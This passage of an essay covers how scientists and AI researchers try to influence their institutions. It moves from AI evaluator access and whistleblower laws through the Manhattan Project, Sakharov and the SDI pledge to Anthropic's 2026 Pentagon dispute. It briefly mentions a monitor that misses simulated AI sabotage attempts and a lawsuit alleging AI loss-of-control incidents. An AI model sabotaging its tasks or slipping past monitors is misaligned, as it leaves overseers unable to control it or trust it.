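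Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. The dismissed researchers think the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that during his last week he saw evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after such a public commitment.

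The researchers' letter probably did not bring about the November agreements. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was already finalising contracts, and it had made commitments under the White House accord. The letter may have made abandoning the plan more embarrassing, but it did not secure the access the researchers wanted.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for the government, which can act on what they find, while METR works under an agreement with the company it assesses and cannot stop a launch. Illinois has moved a little closer to the banking model. Its SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But the audits will check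 compliance, and the developer will still choose and pay the auditor.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee, or use a policy or contract to silence her, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage.

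The Act protects an employee's report only if she makes it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and normally inform directors and officers of reports every quarter. If a dismissed employee shows that her protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

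That rule would suit a dispute like OpenAI's. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably count as covered employees because of their work, and some of their internal warnings may qualify. A court could then make OpenAI produce the evidence it has kept private. But SB 53 does not protect what an employee tells METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor the employee's manager. Staff who talk to evaluators depend on their employer's permission, and the three researchers say OpenAI's permission was unclear.

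From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects far more people than SB 53, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former employees in any role. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. A breach is conduct that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules.

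Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a worker can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, who normally have to respond within three months. She can go public if they fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. If her employer then harms her, it must prove it had another reason. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so an engineer who works in San Francisco under an American contract may have little practical protection, even if her company sells the model in Europe.

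Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion version. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers, and employers could not make them sign these rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

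### A lawful release that an engineer thinks is reckless

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a large company in San Francisco tests a model before release and finds that the company's monitor misses ten of 200 simulated sabotage attempts. Her managers read the results, follow every step of their published framework, accept the risk and set a launch date. No law forbids the launch, but she thinks it is reckless.

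SB 53 can protect her, because testing is her job and the Act does not require her to allege a crime. She would need to explain how the missed sabotage could lead to a disaster on the scale the Act describes. A 5 per cent failure rate in a simulation does not show that by itself, so her case depends on what the model will control after release. SB 53 bars the company from punishing her if she takes her case to the attorney general, but does not protect her if she posts it on X or gives it to METR on her own initiative.

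SB 53 probably doesn't protect a colleague who trains the model and shares her opinion, since assessing risk isn't part of his job. California's general whistleblower law protects him if he reasonably believes the company has broken a law. He could use it if he thought the company had ignored its own framework, because SB 53 penalises large developers for that, but in this example the company followed every step. If he worked at Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, federal law would also protect him if he reported that the company had defrauded investors, for instance by lying to them about safety, but not if he complained only that an honestly described risk was too high.

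An engineer in Dublin with the same worry would have a different argument. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so she could reasonably believe that a launch with a leaky monitor breached that duty, even if the company's lawyers disagreed. The directive would protect her as long as she had reasonable grounds for that belief. It would not cover her if she accepted that the company had met its duty but thought the duty too weak.

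| | Tester in San Francisco | Engineer who trains models in San Francisco | Engineer in Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if she reports a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to a listed recipient | Probably not | Unlikely |
| EU directive and AI Act | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if she reasonably believes the release breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose |
| Federal bill, if Congress passed it | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition | Uncertain |

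None of these laws lets an engineer delay the launch while someone considers her report. The officials who would receive the report also have different powers. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a frontier developer, and a lawful launch would incur none. He can also use other laws. According to ITPro, he sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. It is not publicly known whether employees helped him. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market, so the engineer in Dublin could reach an official who can reverse the release.

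## Scientists in state weapons projects and military contracts

The officials who could stop a state weapons project are usually the ones who ordered it, whereas the engineer in Dublin can complain to officials who did not commission the model. A state that owns a project, or is its main customer, also has powers over scientists that no company has.

A scientist who tells a newspaper about secret military work may go to prison, whereas one who reveals a company's plans usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit. Officials compartmentalize information so that scientists learn only what their own tasks require. In wartime, officials can answer an objection by citing soldiers' lives while withholding the military reports that might confirm or refute that answer. They can also end a scientist's career in the field by withdrawing his security clearance. Scientists can't threaten to join a rival, as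 company researchers can, when the only rival is an enemy state.

Compartmentalization weakens scientists' influence because real authority comes from information. A physicist may understand a bomb better than anyone in government but know nothing about whether the enemy is ready to surrender. If the decision to use the bomb depends mainly on the enemy's intentions, the physicist's expertise gives him little authority over it.

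### The Franck Report

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked under these conditions from 1942. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it. By early 1945 its Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its work, so scientists there had time to think about how the government would use the bomb. In late May Leo Szilard, who had tried to keep fission research secret in 1939, took his worries to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but Byrnes was unimpressed.

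Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had just set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy. Its official function included wartime controls and later publicity, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). On 1 June it nevertheless concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The next day Arthur Compton, director of the Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff on the findings. Seven staff members, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply within ten days.

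*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. Under this proposal, the United States might later use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

The Franck Report's argument against a surprise attack was meant to hold whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. If they couldn't, an arms race would begin as soon as the world knew the bomb worked, so the United States should delay that moment while it built up a stockpile, which would take five or six years. As Compton pointed out in a covering note, the report said little about the lives that would be lost in a longer war.

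The Franck Report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Franck's group expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the one tested in New Mexico five weeks after the report was already about that powerful. Physicists at Los Alamos designed the weapon, and secrecy rules between sites probably kept their latest estimates from the group in Chicago. This underestimate affected the report's argument, because the group doubted that the first bombs would be strong enough to make Japan surrender.

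When Franck joined the project, he obtained Compton's promise that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level. He took the report to Washington on 12 June but was unable to see Stimson, and there is no firm evidence that Stimson ever read it. The report carried a warning that showing it to an unauthorised person would break the Espionage Act, so the scientists who wrote it could not appeal to the public.

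Even after the war, army censors altered the Franck Report. In February 1946, its main drafter, Eugene Rabinowitch, received eight changes to make, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Where the report had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", the censors substituted a phrase about military tactics.

### The Scientific Panel

The Interim Committee had its own scientific advisers: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes this Scientific Panel as the connection between the scientists and the policy makers. Its members were also senior figures in the project, responsible for finishing the bomb.

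The *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (16 June 1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work on atomic weapons before using them. The panel acknowledged that its members' colleagues disagreed about a demonstration, but it could propose none that seemed likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel also said it had no special competence in the political and military questions.

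The panel had good reason for that modesty. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". Yet they had told the government that a demonstration would not work, a judgment that depended as much on Japanese politics as on physics. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice. Officials could say that they had consulted scientists, and the Chicago objection had got no further than the four scientists on the panel.

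Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the committee, later changed his mind and wrote on 27 June that Japan should get two or three days' warning before the attack. His memorandum did not change the plan either, although he had access that Franck lacked.

### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

On 12 July Farrington Daniels, who had taken over as director of the Chicago laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. They chose between five options, shortened here:

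| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
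| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean either a harmless explosion near the coast or an attack on a military base. Compton later wrote that 87 per cent had voted for military use, at least if other means failed. He would have reached that figure by adding 15, 46 and 26 per cent. An opponent of a surprise attack could have added 46, 26 and 11 per cent and said that 83 per cent wanted some kind of demonstration first. Whoever worded the options and passed on the results had more influence than any of the 150 respondents.

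Szilard also wrote a petition to President Truman. He and 69 others in Chicago signed the final version, dated 17 July. They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh his moral responsibility. Nearly as many people signed a separate appeal at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Szilard had asked the physicist Edward Teller to circulate an earlier version of his petition at Los Alamos. Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who thought it improper for scientists to use their prestige in this way, and Teller did not circulate it.

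Szilard gave the petition to Compton to forward through official channels. On 24 July, Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the army issued the order to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. Groves held the petition until 1 August, when he sent it to Stimson's office. Stimson's staff filed it because the president was abroad and they considered the question settled. Truman never saw the petition, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

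Groves's delay may not have changed the outcome, since Truman might have read the petition and ignored it, as his advisers had ignored Bard. The scientists' timing was a bigger handicap. They could have slowed the project in 1943 by leaving, but by July 1945 the army had nearly everything it needed from them, so a threat to resign would have given them little leverage.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure

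Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left before the bomb was ready. He had joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their attempt, he asked to go home.

Security officers accused Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that some of their evidence was false, and they let him leave on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. He said he was worried about his wife in Poland and left on Christmas Eve, so others could not learn from his resignation why he had really left.

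Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that the most common reason other scientists stayed was curiosity about whether it would work. He said that some thought the bomb would save American lives and planned to take up the question of its future after the war, while a few feared for their careers. After leaving the project, he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

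### The campaign for civilian control

The scientists had much more influence after the war. In October 1945 the War Department's allies in Congress introduced the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission open to serving military officers and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee closed its hearings after one day.

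Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence initially supported the bill, but younger scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos objected. They formed local associations, went to Washington to explain atomic energy to legislators and journalists, and united in what became the Federation of American Scientists. The committee reopened its hearings, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a rival bill, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Five full-time civilian commissioners took over from the army the following January.

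The scientists' victory was incomplete, because after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, senators gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee and kept severe secrecy rules. The scientists also had powerful allies, including legislators who disliked the army's attempt to rush the bill. But the case for the scientists' influence is strong, because the War Department had written down what it wanted before they objected, and Congress passed something different.

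Congress was easier for scientists to influence than the wartime command. The bombing of Hiroshima had made the weapon's existence public, so scientists could discuss its political consequences without revealing how to build it. Many had returned to universities and no longer depended on Groves for their jobs. Legislators knew almost nothing about the subject and wanted scientists to explain it, whereas the War Department already had Oppenheimer to advise it. Scientists could also speak directly to any of hundreds of legislators, and the army could not shelve what they said.

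Delay also helped the scientists in October 1945, because the army's bill would fail unless Congress passed it. Its opponents only had to slow it down long enough for others to read it, whereas in July somebody would have had to stop an attack that was already going ahead.

### The hydrogen bomb

The new Atomic Energy Commission gave scientists a formal place in government. Its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, consisted of leading scientists and engineers. After the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

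The committee met from 28 to 30 October. The eight members present advised unanimously against such a programme, though they gave it a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six wrote that the United States should never build one, because it might become a "weapon of genocide". Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon an evil thing in any light, but tied their refusal to a proposal that other countries also pledge not to build it. The commissioners then voted three to two against the programme.

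Truman nevertheless announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. At a final meeting of about seven minutes, he asked his advisory committee of three senior officials whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, which largely decided the question.

Unlike the Chicago scientists, the advisory committee had an official request for its opinion, access to secrets, and agreement among its eight members. But Teller and Lawrence campaigned for the bomb, so Truman could build it without going against the whole profession. Military chiefs and influential legislators also favored building it. The committee's advice concerned what the country should be willing to build and what the Soviet Union would do, and a president had no particular reason to defer to physicists on those questions.

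Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb later contributed to the loss of his security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew it in 1954 after hearings that examined his opposition to the bomb and other matters, including his past associations with communists. Without a clearance, he could not work on American weapons policy anywhere, whereas a dismissed AI researcher can join a competitor within weeks.

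### Andrei Sakharov and nuclear tests

Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. He did come to object to testing bombs in the atmosphere. In 1958 he estimated that the radioactivity from each megaton exploded would eventually harm or kill about 10,000 people. At that rate, a 50-megaton test would harm or kill 500,000 people over thousands of years. He assumed that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm.

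On 10 July 1961 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists that he would resume nuclear testing after a pause of nearly three years. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the United States. Khrushchev answered at dinner, in front of the other guests, that scientists should leave politics to politicians and that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. That October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested, which Sakharov had helped design.

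In September 1962 Andrei Sakharov tried to stop a nuclear test that he thought duplicated another. He appealed to Efim Slavsky, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, and then telephoned Khrushchev. The test went ahead, and Sakharov later recalled putting his head on his desk and weeping.

Sakharov had more success when he proposed a partial test ban. Talks on a complete ban had stalled because the two sides could not agree on inspections to detect underground explosions. That summer a colleague, Viktor Adamsky, had reminded Sakharov of an American idea from 1959 to ban tests everywhere except underground. Sakharov took it to Slavsky, who promised to pass it on. Khrushchev accepted such a ban in July 1963, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August.

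Sakharov was proud of his part, but the idea was already under discussion in Geneva, and the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a new reason to agree. He may at most have helped the Soviet leadership to reconsider it. Even so, his experience fits Aghion and Tirole's model, since officials were more receptive in 1962, when he offered a way around a problem his superiors already had, than in 1961, when he asked Khrushchev to give up something he wanted.

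### The refusal of Strategic Defense Initiative money

American scientists outside the weapons laboratories had more freedom to refuse. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly with lasers or other weapons in space. Two years later physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began a pledge not to seek or accept the programme's money. By mid-1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

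People who had never wanted the programme's money gave up little by signing the pledge, and the programme could do without them. Most of its budget went to companies and government laboratories, with only a small share going to universities, and officials said they had far more applications from academics than they could fund. The pledge therefore did not stop the research, but it showed Congress that many physicists thought the plan would fail. This may have helped the legislators who repeatedly gave Reagan less than he asked for, though cost and doubts about arms control treaties would have given them reasons to do so anyway.

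Officials found one insider's argument harder to dismiss. David Parnas, a software engineer who advised the Pentagon, resigned from one of the programme's panels in 1985. He argued that nobody could trust the programme's software, because no test short of a nuclear war would show how it would behave in one.

### The terms that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was again about whether a technology was reliable enough for war, but this time the scientists had their own company. The main public record is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon users worked with Claude Gov, a version of Claude with looser rules that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive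 cyber operations. The rules still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He wrote in January that his proposals came from understanding how the models behaved, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. He was claiming authority as a researcher, and the claim was stronger on weapons, where testing could support it, than on surveillance, where his argument was partly about the law.

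On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic's representatives that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave them until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the two limits. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

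Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, whereas an ordinary customer could only have bought from someone else.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. According to Lin's order, the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Its researchers could say what Claude was unfit for, but they relied on the Pentagon to keep to the terms. But Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that his department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, the company would have had a say during an operation.

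### Letters from staff at rival companies

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The signatories thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece 2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google employees. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*.

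OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. According to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI seemed to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal and said the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got".

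By 10 March, nearly 900 people had signed the open letter, but Google still made its classified deal in April. Employees could see from the letter how many colleagues at the other company agreed with them, but only executives could refuse a contract.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Dean, also supported Anthropic in court. They argued that punishing the company would make the US less competitive in AI. Executives at rival companies could accept that argument without giving up any military work.

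### The court rulings and the effect of the refusal

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue twice. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found no evidence that the company could sabotage a model already in use. She also noted that Michael had written "we are very close here" about a contract the day after the formal designation.

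A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. The judges did not require malicious intent, and they attributed the designation to the failed negotiations rather than to Anthropic's public statements. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) had made a related argument against Lin's decision, saying it gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

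Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The second designation can still keep Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon until a court overturns it. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), but it could afford to refuse and still listed its shares in November.

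It is unclear how much Anthropic's staff influenced the refusal. Curi reports that researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal, but does not explain how. The two limits had been in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon from the beginning, and Amodei had defended them in public, so he may have refused without pressure from staff.

The refusal restricted the Pentagon's use of Claude, but not immediately. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". But Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use, and he did not withdraw that rule for Anthropic. The Pentagon could buy models on those terms from OpenAI and Google, whose employees had asked them to refuse.
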